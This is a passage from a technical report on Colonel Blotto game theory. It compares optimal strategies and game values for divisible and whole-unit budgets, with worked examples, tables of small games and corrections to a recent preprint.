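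A simple rule also exists for three battlefields. It is a special case of a general method in *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games* (Bichler and Ghosh, 2026), which draws allocations from a few straight line segments. For three equal battlefields and six units, two segments are enough. The player draws t uniformly between 0 and 4 and sends t units to the first battlefield. The other two get 2 − t/2 and 4 − t/2 units, and a coin toss decides which gets the larger amount. The smaller amount is uniform from 0 to 2 and the larger from 2 to 4, so the coin toss makes the allocation to each of these two battlefields uniform from 0 to 4.

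Bichler and Ghosh extend this to any number of battlefields by putting them into at most three groups, coupling the group totals, and dividing each total within its group. With four equal battlefields, a possible result is (u, u, 4 − u, 4 − u). Weinstein had already used lines instead of areas in *Two Notes on the Blotto Game*. He pointed out that all the classic solutions for three battlefields spread the allocations over a two-dimensional region, and gave one that needs only a one-dimensional set. His construction also generalises to more battlefields.

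Gross and Wagner themselves found many alternatives to the disc. With six units, the allocations that put no more than 4 on any battlefield form a regular hexagon whose corners are the six orderings of (0,2,4). In one of their solutions, the player draws from the whole hexagon with a probability density that rises linearly from zero at the centre to the edge. They left the reader to check that this spreads the amount on each battlefield evenly from 0 to 4. The hexagon can be divided into nested outlines, each a copy of the edge scaled by a factor s between 0 and 1, where s has density 3s². On one outline, the amount for the first battlefield is exactly 2 − 2s on one side, 2 + 2s on the opposite side, and spread evenly between those values on the other four. At an amount of 2 + 2u, the sides where the amount is constant contribute u²/4 to the density and the other four contribute (1 − u²)/4,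 which add up to 1/4 for every u.

The player can also replace the hexagon with six copies a third as wide, one in each corner, and roll a die to choose one. In each small hexagon, one battlefield receives an amount in the bottom third of the range from 0 to 4, one in the middle third and one in the top third. Over the six hexagons, each battlefield gets each third equally often, so the marginals remain uniform. The six copies cover two-thirds of the original area, and repeating the replacement makes the area as small as one likes. Gross and Wagner called the resulting figure a "snowflake".

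*An Algorithmic Solution to the Blotto Game using Multi-marginal Couplings* (Perchet, Rigollet and Le Gouic, 2022) shows that amounts each uniform between 0 and their own limit can be coupled to always add up to a fixed total if and only if no limit exceeds half the sum of the limits. With equal budgets and K equal battlefields, every limit is 2a, so this condition holds whenever K is at least 2.

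Gross and Wagner believed that every solution for three equal battlefields has uniform marginals, but they could not prove it. Bichler and Ghosh credit Roberson (2006) with the proof. The continuous game therefore has many optimal couplings but only one optimal marginal, so a strategy that uses only whole numbers, or any other finite set of amounts, is never optimal in it.

### Six whole units on three battlefields

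In the integer game (6,6;3), one optimal strategy is to play (0,2,4) in random order. Each battlefield then receives 0, 2 or 4 units with probability 1/3 each. An opponent who sends x units to a battlefield expects to earn (x − 2)/3 there, if x is at most 5. With 3 units, for instance, he beats 0 and 2 but loses to 4, for an average of 1/3.

If his allocation has no pile above 5, his three expected payoffs add up to (6 − 6)/3 = 0. The only other option is to send all six units to one battlefield. That pile earns 1, the most possible on a battlefield, rather than the 4/3 given by the formula. Each of the two empty battlefields earns him −2/3, so his total is 1 − 2/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, a net payoff of −1/9. No allocation of six units has a positive expected payoff against this strategy, so it is optimal.

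Following the continuous solution would instead make 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally likely on each battlefield. This is also possible in whole units. The player can choose with equal probability between (0,4,2), (1,2,3), (2,0,4), (3,3,0) and (4,1,1), which give every battlefield each number from 0 to 4 exactly once. Perchet and colleagues also cover couplings of this kind, which require the upper limits to add up to an even number. Here they add up to 12.

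The table gives the opponent's expected payoff on one battlefield against these two strategies and against the continuous one.

| Opponent sends | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| against 0, 2 or 4 | −2/3 | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| against 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 | −4/5 | −2/5 | 0 | 2/5 | 4/5 | 1 | 1 |
| against any amount from 0 to 4 | −1 | −1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

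Each row follows a straight line through 0 at x = 2 until it reaches the maximum of 1, so all three strategies are safe against an opponent with whole units. They differ in how much he loses by overloading a battlefield, and he loses more when the line is steeper. If he plays (5,1,0), he breaks even against the random ordering of (0,2,4), but his net payoff is −1/15 against the whole-number uniform strategy and −1/6 against the continuous one.

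The odd distribution for an average of 2, which puts equal probability on 1 and 3, would give the same payoffs as the continuous strategy in the last row. But the player cannot use it here, because three odd numbers cannot add up to six.

### Hart's parity conditions

When both players average a whole number m in General Lotto, the odd distribution, the even distribution and every mixture of the two are optimal. Hart showed that a player with exactly A = mK units to divide among K battlefields can implement the even distribution if and only if A is even, and the odd one if and only if A and K are both even or both odd.

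The conditions are necessary because even numbers have an even sum and the sum of K odd numbers has the same parity as K. To show that they are sufficient, Hart gave explicit allocations, which Dziubiński restates as tables built from blocks of two and three battlefields. A block of two receives (0, 2m), (2, 2m − 2) and so on up to (2m, 0), all equally likely. An even number of battlefields divides into such pairs, and an odd number also needs one block of three. For the odd distribution, the player takes the even solution for an average one unit lower and adds one unit to every battlefield.

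On three battlefields the two distributions take turns:

| Units a side | Average | Even distribution | Odd distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | impossible | (1,1,1) |
| 6 | 2 | (0,2,4) | impossible |
| 9 | 3 | impossible | (1,3,5) |
| 12 | 4 | five allocations, given below | impossible |

With 12 units, the player picks (0,4,8), (2,6,4), (4,8,0), (0,6,6) or (2,8,2) with equal probability and assigns the three numbers to the battlefields in random order. Each of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 appears three times among the fifteen numbers.

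At least one of the two distributions is always available. The even distribution works when A is even. When A is odd, K must also be odd because it divides A, so the odd distribution works. If K is even, both work. With eight units on four battlefields, for example, a player can split the battlefields into two pairs and assign each pair (0,4), (2,2) or (4,0), or put 1 and 3 on each pair in random order.

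The continuous game has no such alternation. Doubling a divisible budget doubles every amount in the solution. In the integer game, (1,1,1) is optimal with three units, but with six units its doubled version, (2,2,2), loses to (3,3,0).

### Budgets that do not divide evenly

If K does not divide A, the only optimal General Lotto strategy is the mixture that uses the even distribution up to 2m with probability 1 − α and the odd one up to 2m + 1 with probability α, where α = R/K. Hart showed that this mixture can always be implemented when budgets are equal, so parity is not an obstacle.

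In Borel's own game, (7,7;3), m is 2 and α is 1/3. Each battlefield should receive 0, 2 or 4 units with probability 2/9 each, and 1, 3 or 5 units with probability 1/9 each. The player can do this by picking (5,2,0), (4,3,0) or (4,2,1) with equal probability and putting its numbers in random order, since 0, 2 and 4 each appear twice among the nine numbers and 1, 3 and 5 each appear once. An opponent who sends x units to a battlefield scores (3x − 7)/9 there on average for x up to 5, and less than that for larger x, so no allocation of seven units has a positive expected total.

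With four units, each battlefield should receive 0 or 2 units with probability 1/3 each, and 1 or 3 with probability 1/6 each. The player cannot have one odd pile every time, as he does with seven units, because a total of four requires an even number of odd piles. Instead, he chooses (2,2,0) or (3,1,0) with equal probability and assigns the piles to battlefields at random.

The unequal probabilities in Borel's game are hard to guess from the continuous solution, which makes every amount from 0 to 4⅔ equally likely. No uniform distribution on the whole numbers from 0 up to some limit has the required mean of 7/3, since stopping at 4 gives 2 and stopping at 5 gives 2.5. A reasonable compromise with that mean is to send each number from 0 to 4 with probability 8/45 and 5 with probability 1/9. The player can do this by picking a split at random from a list of fifteen and assigning its parts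 to the battlefields in random order. The list contains (5,2,0) three times, (5,1,1) twice, (4,3,0) five times, (4,2,1) three times, and (3,3,1) and (3,2,2) once each.

This strategy is not optimal, because an opponent can gain by playing (3,2,2). But smoothing out the difference between odd and even numbers loses very little here, because the opponent's net payoff is only 1/135, or a lead of about two battlefields in a hundred games.

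When 2a is a whole number, the direct whole-number copy of the continuous solution is the uniform distribution on 0, 1, …, 2a. If a is whole, this distribution is a mixture of the odd and even distributions. If a is halfway between two whole numbers, it is the only optimal General Lotto strategy. In either case, the player can couple the draws across battlefields so that they always add up to the budget, which makes the copy exactly optimal.

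### The spectrum of whole-number solutions

The integer game often has many optimal strategies. In 2017 Dziubiński constructed additional ones for equal budgets and introduced the spectrum, which summarises a strategy by the fractions of battlefields that receive 0 units, 1 unit, 2 units and so on. He found every spectrum that an optimal strategy can have in Colonel Lotto when K divides A.

The game (6,6;3) is small enough to solve by hand. Six units can be split into three piles in seven ways, and comparing them shows which mixtures are optimal. An optimal mixture never uses (6,0,0) or (5,1,0), and it can give (4,2,0) any probability. It gives (3,3,0) and (4,1,1) the same probability, which equals the probability of (3,2,1) plus three times that of (2,2,2).

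Every strategy that meets these conditions has a spectrum that mixes the even distribution (0, 2 and 4 equally likely) with the odd distribution (1 and 3 equally likely). Odd numbers can make up any share of the spectrum from zero to two-thirds. The share is zero if the player always uses (4,2,0), and two-thirds if he uses (3,3,0), (4,1,1) and (3,2,1) with equal probability. It cannot be higher, because three numbers that add up to six cannot all be odd. The whole-number uniform strategy has a share of two-fifths.

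In Colonel Blotto, having the right spectrum is necessary but not sufficient for a strategy to be optimal. A player who always sends 0 to the first battlefield, 2 to the second and 4 to the third has the same spectrum as one who shuffles these numbers, but loses to (1,3,2). The optimal integer strategies are harder to describe completely, and Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski wrote in 2024 that a general description remained elusive. In the continuous game, all optimal strategies use the same uniform marginal, so there is no comparable variety of spectra.

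### Rounding the continuous solution

The maximum sent to any one battlefield carries over fairly well from divisible budgets to whole units. A player with a divisible budget never sends more than 2a to a battlefield. In Hart's solutions, the maximum is 2m or 2m − 1 when K divides A, and 2m + 1 when it does not, so it is always within one unit of 2a. It can be above or below 2a, since it is 5 both in Borel's game, where 2a is 4⅔, and with eight units on three battlefields, where 2a is 5⅓. One unit can still matter a great deal when budgets are small. With three units on three battlefields, a player whose maximum is 1 always plays (1,1,1), while a player whose maximum is 2 has to randomise.

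The even spread carries over too, and in some games rounding each amount to the nearest odd number gives an integer solution exactly. With nine units on three battlefields, the amounts in Gross and Wagner's solution with six small hexagons range from 0 to 6, and every draw puts one battlefield between 0 and 2, one between 2 and 4 and one between 4 and 6. The amounts therefore always round to 1, 3 and 5 in some order, which is Hart's solution. With three units, every amount lies between 0 and 2 and rounds to 1, giving (1,1,1).

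The same method fails with six units because every amount rounds to 1 or 3, and three odd numbers can't add up to six. Under the coin-toss rule described earlier, the rounded allocation uses five units half the time and goes over budget with seven the other half.

He might instead keep the coin-toss rule but use only draws that are already whole, in which the first battlefield gets 0, 2 or 4 units. All six resulting allocations, such as (0,2,4) and (2,1,3), spend exactly six units, but the strategy is not optimal because it loses to (0,3,3) by an average net payoff of 1/9. Shuffling the battlefields only reduces the loss to 1/27, because the player never uses (4,1,1) to balance his use of (3,2,1).

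Integer solutions also no longer fully protect a player whose opponent can divide his units. Against the random ordering of (0,2,4), the opponent can play (2.01, 2.01, 1.98). He beats 0 and 2 on each of the first two battlefields and only 0 on the third, which gives him a net payoff of 1/9. The same reply earns 1/15 against the whole-number uniform strategy. These gains shrink as the units become smaller relative to the budget. If a player with 600 units on three battlefields makes each allocation uniform over the even numbers from 0 to 400, an opponent with a divisible budget of 600 can gain at most 1/603.

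## Unequal budgets on equal battlefields

When one player has more units than the other, the value is no longer 0 and can differ between the two versions of the game. In some small games the stronger player does exactly as well with whole units as with a divisible budget, but in others whole units reduce his advantage by as much as a fifth.

With a divisible budget, the uniform strategy from General Lotto still guarantees the stronger player 1 − B/A. The weaker player's General Lotto strategy sends up to 2a = 2A/K to a battlefield, which may exceed his whole budget B. For example, if the stronger player has four units on three battlefields, 2A/K is 8/3, which is within a weaker player's budget of three units but exceeds a budget of two.

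### Three ranges in the continuous game

Roberson's 2006 solution splits the continuous game with three or more battlefields into ranges of the ratio B/A, which this report calls balanced, lopsided and extreme. If B/A is below 1/K, the stronger player sends a units to every battlefield and wins them all, so the value is 1.

| Range of B/A | Weaker player, per battlefield | Stronger player, per battlefield | Value |
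|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced: 2/K to 1 | 0 with probability 1 − B/A, otherwise uniform from 0 to 2a | uniform from 0 to 2a | 1 − B/A |
| Lopsided: 1/(K − 1) to 2/K | 0 with probability 1 − 2/K, otherwise uniform from 0 to B | exactly B with probability 2a/B − 1, otherwise uniform from 0 to B | 1 − 4/K + 4A/(K²B) |
| Extreme: 1/K to 1/(K − 1) | a few separate amounts | a few separate amounts | 1 − 4(N − 1)/(K²N) |

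In the last row, N is the smallest whole number greater than B/d, where d = A − (K − 1)B is what the stronger player has left after matching the weaker player's whole budget on every battlefield except one.

In the balanced range, the marginals and the value are those of General Lotto in real numbers, and the only question is whether the players can meet their budgets exactly. Bichler and Ghosh build the weaker player's coupling in stages. In (4,3;3), he should contest each battlefield with probability 3/4, so he contests 9/4 battlefields on average. They first randomise which battlefields he contests, so that he contests two with probability 3/4 and all three with probability 1/4. They then couple the amounts.

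He can do that by mixing two kinds of allocation. With probability 3/4, he leaves one battlefield empty, draws w uniformly between 1/3 and 8/3, and sends w and 3 − w to the other two. Otherwise he draws t uniformly between 0 and 1 and sends t/3, 1/3 + 7t/3 and 8(1 − t)/3. In both cases he assigns the amounts to battlefields at random. Every allocation uses exactly three units, and each battlefield gets nothing with probability 1/4 and otherwise an amount uniformly distributed between 0 and 8/3.

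In the lopsided range, the weaker player has a simpler strategy. He picks two battlefields at random, draws w uniformly between 0 and B, and sends w to one and B − w to the other. If the stronger player sends x ≤ B to a battlefield, he loses it with probability (2/K)(1 − x/B), so his net payoff there is 1 − (4/K)(1 − x/B). Averaging this payoff over the K battlefields gives the value in the table.

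In (4,2;3), at the edge of this range, the stronger player sends 2 units to a random battlefield and splits the other 2 between the remaining battlefields, with every split equally likely. If the weaker player sends y units to a battlefield, with y below 2, he wins it with probability y/3, so his two units win him 2/3 of a battlefield on average. The stronger player's net payoff is (3 − 2 × 2/3)/3 = 5/9, compared with 1/2 in General Lotto. The weaker player does better in General Lotto because he can sometimes send more than he has.

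### When the stronger player has more than twice as much on three battlefields

*The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game* (Roberson and Kvasov, 2010) explains why the solution changes again when A exceeds (K − 1)B. The weaker player never sends more than B to a battlefield, so the stronger player has little reason to do so either. But if he leaves one battlefield empty and sends at most B to each of the others, he cannot spend his whole budget. His allocation to a battlefield can therefore no longer go as low as 0.

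The game (7,3;3) is in this extreme range. Here d = 7 − 2 × 3 = 1 and B/d = 3, so N = 4 and the value is 1 − 12/36 = 2/3. Both players have optimal strategies that use only a few different amounts.

The stronger player divides his seven units into nine equal blocks of 7/9 each. With equal probability, he splits them 4, 4 and 1 or 4, 3 and 2, and assigns these amounts to the battlefields in random order. Each battlefield then gets 1, 2 or 3 blocks with probability 1/6 each, and 4 blocks with probability 1/2. The weaker player's three units make only 27/7 blocks, which is less than 4. He must send more than j blocks to beat j, so his chances of winning the three battlefields add up to at most 3/6. He therefore wins at most half a battlefield on average, and the stronger player's net payoff is at least (2.5 − 0.5)/3 = 2/3.

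The weaker player picks two battlefields at random and sends them 0 and 3, 1 and 2, 2 and 1, or 3 and 0 units, with equal probability. Each battlefield then gets 1, 2 or 3 units with probability 1/6 each, which makes nine cases across the three battlefields. The stronger player must now send more than j units to beat j, so his seven units can beat at most six of the nine cases, for example by playing (3.1, 3.1, 0.8). He loses the other three, which amounts to half a battlefield on average and again gives 2/3.

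The same method works throughout the extreme range. The stronger player divides his budget into (K − 1)N + 1 blocks of size d and sends N blocks to each of K − 2 battlefields. He splits the remaining N + 1 blocks between the last two as j and N + 1 − j, with j equally likely to be any number from 1 to N. The weaker player's budget, B, is less than N × d. He splits it between two random battlefields in multiples of B/(N − 1).

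### Ties, and what Roberson corrected

Ties matter more when budgets are unequal. In (5,3;3), the value from the table is 1 − 4/3 + 20/27 = 11/27, or about 0.407, so the weaker player should win 8/9 of a battlefield on average. The stronger player sends exactly 3 units to each battlefield with probability 1/9. If ties are split equally, the weaker player can therefore gain an extra 1/18 of a battlefield on average by sending all three units to one battlefield.

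The stronger player can send 3.001 instead of 3, but that leaves him slightly less for the other battlefields. With equal splitting, he can guarantee himself an amount as close to 11/27 as he likes, but not exactly 11/27. The game still has a value but no exact equilibrium.

Roberson and Kvasov avoid this problem by changing the tie rule. They study a related game in which players keep whatever they do not spend and the stronger player wins any tie at the weaker player's full budget. When A exceeds (K − 1)B, the weaker player wins ties at d. Roberson and Kvasov note that other rules work similarly as long as no player needs to bid slightly above a particular amount. Bichler and Ghosh keep the equal split of ties and prove directly that the value exists, because earlier papers cite general existence theorems whose conditions can fail in this game.

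The tie rule can also change the value when B is exactly A/K. In (6,2;3), a stronger player who wins all ties can win everything with (2,2,2), so the value is 1. If ties are split equally, (2,2,2) gives him only 2/3 against an opponent who puts both units on one battlefield. He does better with (2.1, 2.1, 1.8) in random order, which guarantees 7/9, and the weaker player can prevent him from getting more by putting both units on a random battlefield.

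In *Errata*, Roberson (2010) corrected the 2006 paper by moving the boundary B/A = 2/K from the balanced range to the lopsided one and withdrawing the claim that the stronger player's marginals are unique in the lopsided range. The payoffs did not change.

The game (6,4;3), which lies on that boundary, shows why uniqueness fails. The stronger player's marginal in the table is uniform from 0 to 4, but he can also play (2,2,2) every time. Beating two of his battlefields would take more than four units, and tying two takes all four, so the weaker player can at best win one and lose two, or tie two and lose one. Either result gives the stronger player 1/3, the value of the game.

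### Four units against three, in full

In whole units, the game (4,3;3) has 15 allocations for the stronger player and 10 for the weaker. Both players can assign their piles to battlefields at random, so it is enough to compare the four ways of splitting four units with the three ways of splitting three. The table gives the stronger player's net payoff in ninths.

| Stronger player's piles | against 3, 0, 0 | against 2, 1, 0 | against 1, 1, 1 |
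|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| 3, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, 2, 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Each entry adds up the results of all nine pairs of piles, as in Colonel Lotto.

The last row is at least as good as every other row in every column, so the stronger player should play (2,1,1) in random order, which guarantees him at least 2/9. The weaker player can hold him to 2/9 by playing (2,1,0) in random order, because no entry in the middle column is larger than 2. The value is therefore 2/9, compared with 1/4 in the continuous game.

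This solution keeps some features of the continuous marginals. The weaker player leaves a battlefield empty with probability 1/3, compared with 1/4 in the continuous solution, and neither player sends more than two units to any battlefield, compared with a continuous maximum of 8/3. But the stronger player never leaves a battlefield empty and sends one unit twice as often as two, which rounding his uniform marginal would not suggest.

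### Formulas for the integer game

Larger games need formulas. Hart solved the integer game when both players' averages lie strictly between the same two whole numbers, and Dziubiński's November 2025 preprint covers many of the other cases. The table combines their results, with two corrections to the preprint that are explained below. To shorten the formulas, let D = K²m(m + 1).

| Condition | Value of the integer game |
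|---|---|
| B below m | 1 |
| B = m | 1 − (K − R)/K² |
| K divides A, A and K are both even or both odd, B at least 2m − 2 | (A − B)/A |
| K does not divide A, B even, from 2m to Km | (A − B)/A − (B/A) × R(K − R)/D |
| K does not divide A, B odd, above 2m and up to Km | (A − B)/A − (B/A) × R(K − R)/D + min(R, K − R)/D |
| K does not divide A, B above Km | (A − B)/(K(m + 1)) |

As an exception to the row for odd B, Dziubiński's construction for the stronger player does not work on three battlefields when A is 7, 13 or 19.

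When K divides A and the two have the same parity, the stronger player can implement the odd distribution. In (9,7;3), he does so by playing (5,3,1) in random order, which guarantees him 1 − b/m = 2/9.

The weaker player plays (6,1,0), (5,2,0) or (4,3,0) with equal probability, again in random order. Each battlefield gets nothing with probability 1/3 and each number from 1 to 6 with probability 1/9. Sending x units to a battlefield earns the stronger player at most (2x − 4)/9. Over the three battlefields this adds up to at most (18 − 12)/9 = 2/3, or an average net payoff of 2/9 per battlefield. This strategy closely resembles the continuous one, which leaves a battlefield empty with probability 2/9 and otherwise sends an amount drawn uniformly from 0 to 6.

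(A − B)/A is the value of General Lotto in real numbers, but it equals the continuous Blotto value only when B is at least 2A/K. Dziubiński describes it as the value of the continuous game, though some of the games he solves have smaller B. In one of these, (9,4;3), the integer value is (A − B)/A = 5/9, or 0.556. The continuous game is in the extreme range with N = 5, and its value is 29/45, or 0.644. The weaker player can hold a whole-unit opponent to 5/9 by playing (4,0,0) two-thirds of the time and (2,2,0) otherwise, in random order.

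### Remainders and odd budgets

If K does not divide A, the remainder lowers the stronger player's payoff by (B/A) × R(K − R)/D, the same amount as in whole-number General Lotto. When B is even and at least 2m, the weaker player can implement his only optimal General Lotto strategy, which uses only even numbers, and the stronger player can implement one of his many optimal strategies, so the value is the same as in General Lotto.

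If the weaker player's budget is odd, at least one of his K piles must be odd on every draw, so on average at least 1/K of his piles are odd. Dziubiński solves a version of General Lotto with this requirement, in which the weaker player must put probability at least 1/K on odd numbers. If both players' solutions are implementable, the Blotto game has the same value, by the same argument as before.

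For (4,3;3), the ordinary General Lotto game has averages 4/3 and 1, and its value is 1/6. When the stronger player sends 2, 1 and 1 in random order, his average payoff on a battlefield depends on how many units the weaker player sends there.

| Weaker player sends | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger player's payoff | 1 | 1/3 | −2/3 | −1 |

A weaker player who could send 0 or 2 units with equal probability would hold the stronger player to (1 − 2/3)/2 = 1/6. Sending 1 uses the same number of units on average but gives the stronger player 1/3, which is 1/6 more. When three units are split into three piles, at least one pile must be odd, so the stronger player gains at least a third of 1/6, or 1/18. The total is then at least 1/6 + 1/18 = 2/9, which matches the full table.

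Not every optimal General Lotto strategy gives him this gain. If he sends only odd numbers, 1 with probability 5/6 and 3 with probability 1/6, he gets exactly 1/6 when the weaker player sends 1. The constrained game selects the optimal strategies that earn the gain against odd piles.

### Two corrections to the preprint

In the first version of the preprint, the formula for odd B has max(R, K − R) where the table above has min(R, K − R). The same error appears in the statement of the constrained game's value, but the proof in the appendix gives the smaller number. The table for (4,3;3) shows independently that max is wrong. The formula would then give 5/18, but the weaker player can hold the stronger player to 2/9 by playing (2,1,0) in random order.

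The slip matters because Dziubiński concludes from the formula that the stronger player can get more than (A − B)/A when the weaker budget is odd, so whole units would sometimes help him. With the corrected formula, this would require B × max(R, K − R) to be less than A, which is impossible when B is at least 2m + 1. If R is at most K/2, then (2m + 1)(K − R) − A equals (m + 1)(K − 2R), which is at least zero. If R is larger, (2m + 1)R − A equals m(2R − K), which is positive.

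In every case that the formulas cover, the stronger player's value in the integer game is at most his value in the continuous game. The two are equal when R = K/2 and B = 2m + 1. In (6,3;4), for example, both values are 1/2. In the integer game, the stronger player guarantees 1/2 by playing (2,2,1,1) in random order, and the weaker player holds him to it by playing (3,0,0,0) or (2,1,0,0) with equal probability, also in random order.

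The second correction concerns B = m. The stronger player sends m units to K − R battlefields and m + 1 to the other R, and the weaker player puts his whole budget on one random battlefield, where he ties with probability (K − R)/K. The value is therefore 1 − (K − R)/K². Dziubiński's proof gives this expression, but the preprint then simplifies it incorrectly to R/K². For (7,2;3), the value is 7/9, but the simplified formula gives 1/9.

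In that game, the stronger player would win every battlefield if budgets were divisible, because he could send 7/3 units to each and his opponent has only 2. With whole units, his most even split leaves two battlefields with only 2 units.

### Eight small games compared

The integer values in this table come from comparing every pair of splits, as for (4,3;3). The last two columns give one optimal strategy for each player, and the piles go to the battlefields in random order.

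| Game | Whole units | Divisible budget | Stronger player | Weaker player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9,7;3) | 2/9 = 0.222 | 2/9 = 0.222 | 5,3,1 | 6,1,0 or 5,2,0 or 4,3,0, equally likely |
| (6,4;3) | 1/3 = 0.333 | 1/3 = 0.333 | 2,2,2 | 4,0,0 (2/3) or 2,2,0 (1/3) |
| (6,5;3) | 4/27 = 0.148 | 1/6 = 0.167 | 3,2,1 (2/3) or 3,3,0 (1/3) | 3,2,0 (2/3) or 4,1,0 (1/3) |
| (4,3;3) | 2/9 = 0.222 | 1/4 = 0.250 | 2,1,1 | 2,1,0 |
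| (7,5;3) | 5/18 = 0.278 | 2/7 = 0.286 | 3,3,1 or 3,2,2, equally likely | 4,1,0 or 3,2,0, equally likely |
| (5,3;3) | 7/18 = 0.389 | 11/27 = 0.407 | 3,1,1 or 2,2,1, equally likely | 3,0,0 or 2,1,0, equally likely |
| (4,2;3) | 4/9 = 0.444 | 5/9 = 0.556 | 2,1,1 | 2,0,0 |
| (7,3;3) | 5/9 = 0.556 | 2/3 = 0.667 | 3,3,1 | 3,0,0 |

The two largest gaps are both 1/9, and they occur where the weaker player's best plan is to put everything on one battlefield. In (4,2;3), the weaker player's two units tie with the stronger player's pile of 2 a third of the time. With a divisible budget, the stronger player would send 2.001 and win instead. This gains him a third of a battlefield on average, which equals the 1/9 gap. In whole units he needs 3 to beat 2, and (3,1,0) leaves a battlefield empty and earns only 1/3 against the same plan.

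The formulas do not cover (7,5;3), one of the exceptions for odd B on three battlefields. The formula for odd B still gives the right value, 2/7 − 5/189 + 1/54 = 5/18, so at least in this game the exception comes from the construction, not the formula.

The formulas also leave out (6,4;3) and (6,5;3). In both games K divides A, but A is even and K is odd, so the stronger player cannot implement the odd distribution, which is his only optimal General Lotto strategy. How this affects the game depends on the weaker player's budget.

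| Weaker player's budget against 6 units on three battlefields | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer value | 2/3 | 13/27 | 1/3 | 4/27 | 0 |
| (A − B)/A | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |

The parity problem does not lower the stronger player's payoff when the weaker player has an even budget, but lowers it by 1/54 when the weaker player has 3 or 5 units. So with A = 6 an odd budget helps the weaker player, whereas in (4,3;3) it hurts the weaker player. The value is therefore not always lower when an optimal General Lotto strategy is not implementable, but the transfer argument cannot show whether it is.

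### Smaller units and the unsolved range

The integer game should approach the continuous one as the units get smaller, and in the balanced range the formulas show how quickly. The game (4,3;3) has value 2/9, or about 0.2222, while the continuous value is 0.25. Cutting every unit in half gives (8,6;3), whose value is still 2/9. Cutting each unit into four gives (16,12;3), with value 11/45, or about 0.2444, and cutting each into ten gives (40,30;3), with value about 0.2491.

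Outside the balanced range, Dziubiński's results leave some games unsolved. Let m be A/K rounded down. The open games are those with B strictly between m and 2m − 2 when K divides A, and strictly between m and 2m otherwise. As the units get smaller, the corresponding bounds on B/A approach 1/K and 2/K, so the unsolved part of the integer game is essentially the lopsided and extreme ranges that Roberson solved for divisible budgets. In both versions, the difficulty begins when the weaker player's budget is smaller than the largest pile in his General Lotto strategy.

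Small games in this range, such as (7,3;3), are easy to solve by hand. For larger ones, such as 20 units against 6 or 7 on four battlefields, the formulas for neighbouring cases give bounds on the value. The stronger player can implement the odd distribution, which guarantees him at least 1 − B/A, or 0.70 against 6 units and 0.65 against 7. The value against 5 units is 1 − 4/16 = 0.75, and an extra unit never hurts the weaker player, so the value against 6 or 7 units is at most 0.75.

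Roberson's continuous solution gives 13/16 (0.8125) for 6 units and 5/7 (about 0.714) for 7. The first value is too high by at least 0.06, so it overstates the stronger player's advantage, while the second lies within the possible range.

With enough units, though, the continuous solution can solve an integer game that the formulas leave unsolved. In the continuous game (7,3;3), the stronger player's strategy uses blocks of 7/9 and the weaker player's uses whole units. Cutting each unit into nine gives the game (63,27;3), where both strategies use only whole numbers. The stronger player plays (28,28,7) or (28,21,14) with equal probability, and the weaker player splits his 27 units between two random battlefields as 0 and 27, 9 and 18, 18 and 9, or 27 and 0.

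Both guarantees hold against any opponent with a divisible budget, so they also hold against one with whole units. The value of (63,27;3) is therefore exactly 2/3, and there is no need to search its payoff table of 2,080 rows and 406 columns. This method works because some optimal strategies in the extreme range use only a few different amounts. It cannot work in the balanced range, where the stronger player's only optimal marginal is uniform, as it is with equal budgets.

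## Two battlefields: where ties and small steps matter most

With two battlefields, a player chooses only how much to send to the first, because the rest of his budget goes to the second. This makes the game simple enough to solve completely, both in whole units and with a divisible budget.

General Lotto is little help when the budgets differ. Its solution has the weaker player put up to 2A/K units on a battlefield, which for K = 2 is A, the stronger player's entire budget. The weaker player can do this only if A = B, and then the payoff is always 0, because the players win one battlefield each if their allocations differ and tie on both if they match.

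### Catching a point with a window

Let d = A − B be the gap between the budgets. The stronger player sends x units to the first battlefield and A − x to the second, and the weaker player sends y and B − y. The stronger player wins the first battlefield if x > y, and the second if A − x > B − y, which is the same as y > x − d. He therefore wins both exactly when

x − d < y < x.

His net payoff is then 1. If y equals x or x − d, he wins one battlefield and ties the other, for a payoff of 1/2. In all other cases each player wins one battlefield and the payoff is 0. In effect, the weaker player hides at a point y between 0 and B, and the stronger player tries to catch him with a window of width d.

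Gross and Wagner solved the divisible game for any two budgets, and the window picture gives a short proof. Let N be A/d rounded down, and r the remainder, so that A = Nd + r. Since r is less than d, N windows laid end to end are longer than B and can cover every y the weaker player might choose. The stronger player picks one of these windows at random, which catches any y with probability 1/N. The weaker player picks at random from N points between 0 and B that are at least d apart. A window then contains at most one of the points, or has two of them exactly on its edges, which counts the same as containing one. The value is therefore 1/N.

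In Gross and Wagner's version, the stronger player sends one of N amounts (p, p + d, p + 2d and so on) to the first battlefield, where p is any number strictly between r and d. The weaker player chooses among N evenly spaced amounts from 0 to B. Setting K = 2 in Roberson's formula for the extreme range also gives 1/N.

The value does not change smoothly with the budgets.

| B/A | below 1/2 | 1/2 to 2/3 | 2/3 to 3/4 | 3/4 to 4/5 |
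|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

Each range includes its lower end but not its upper end. Against a weaker player with 4 units, a stronger player with exactly 6 gets 1/3. With 6.01 he gets 1/2, and more units don't help him until he has more than 8, when he wins everything.

The General Lotto value, 1 − B/A, has no such jumps. With two battlefields, the uniform strategy still guarantees the stronger player this value, but it is the best he can do only when A/d is a whole number. With budgets of 5 and 3, the uniform strategy earns him 0.4, while a coin toss between (1.5, 3.5) and (3.5, 1.5) earns 0.5.

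Gross and Wagner also allowed one battlefield to be worth more than the other. The same amounts remain optimal, but their probabilities form a geometric sequence. Suppose the budgets are 3 and 2 and the first battlefield is worth twice as much as the second. The stronger player sends 1/2, 3/2 or 5/2 units to the first battlefield with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The weaker player sends 0, 1 or 2 units there with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, concentrating on the less valuable battlefield. The stronger player's average lead is 3/7 of the total value.

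### Every equilibrium of the divisible game

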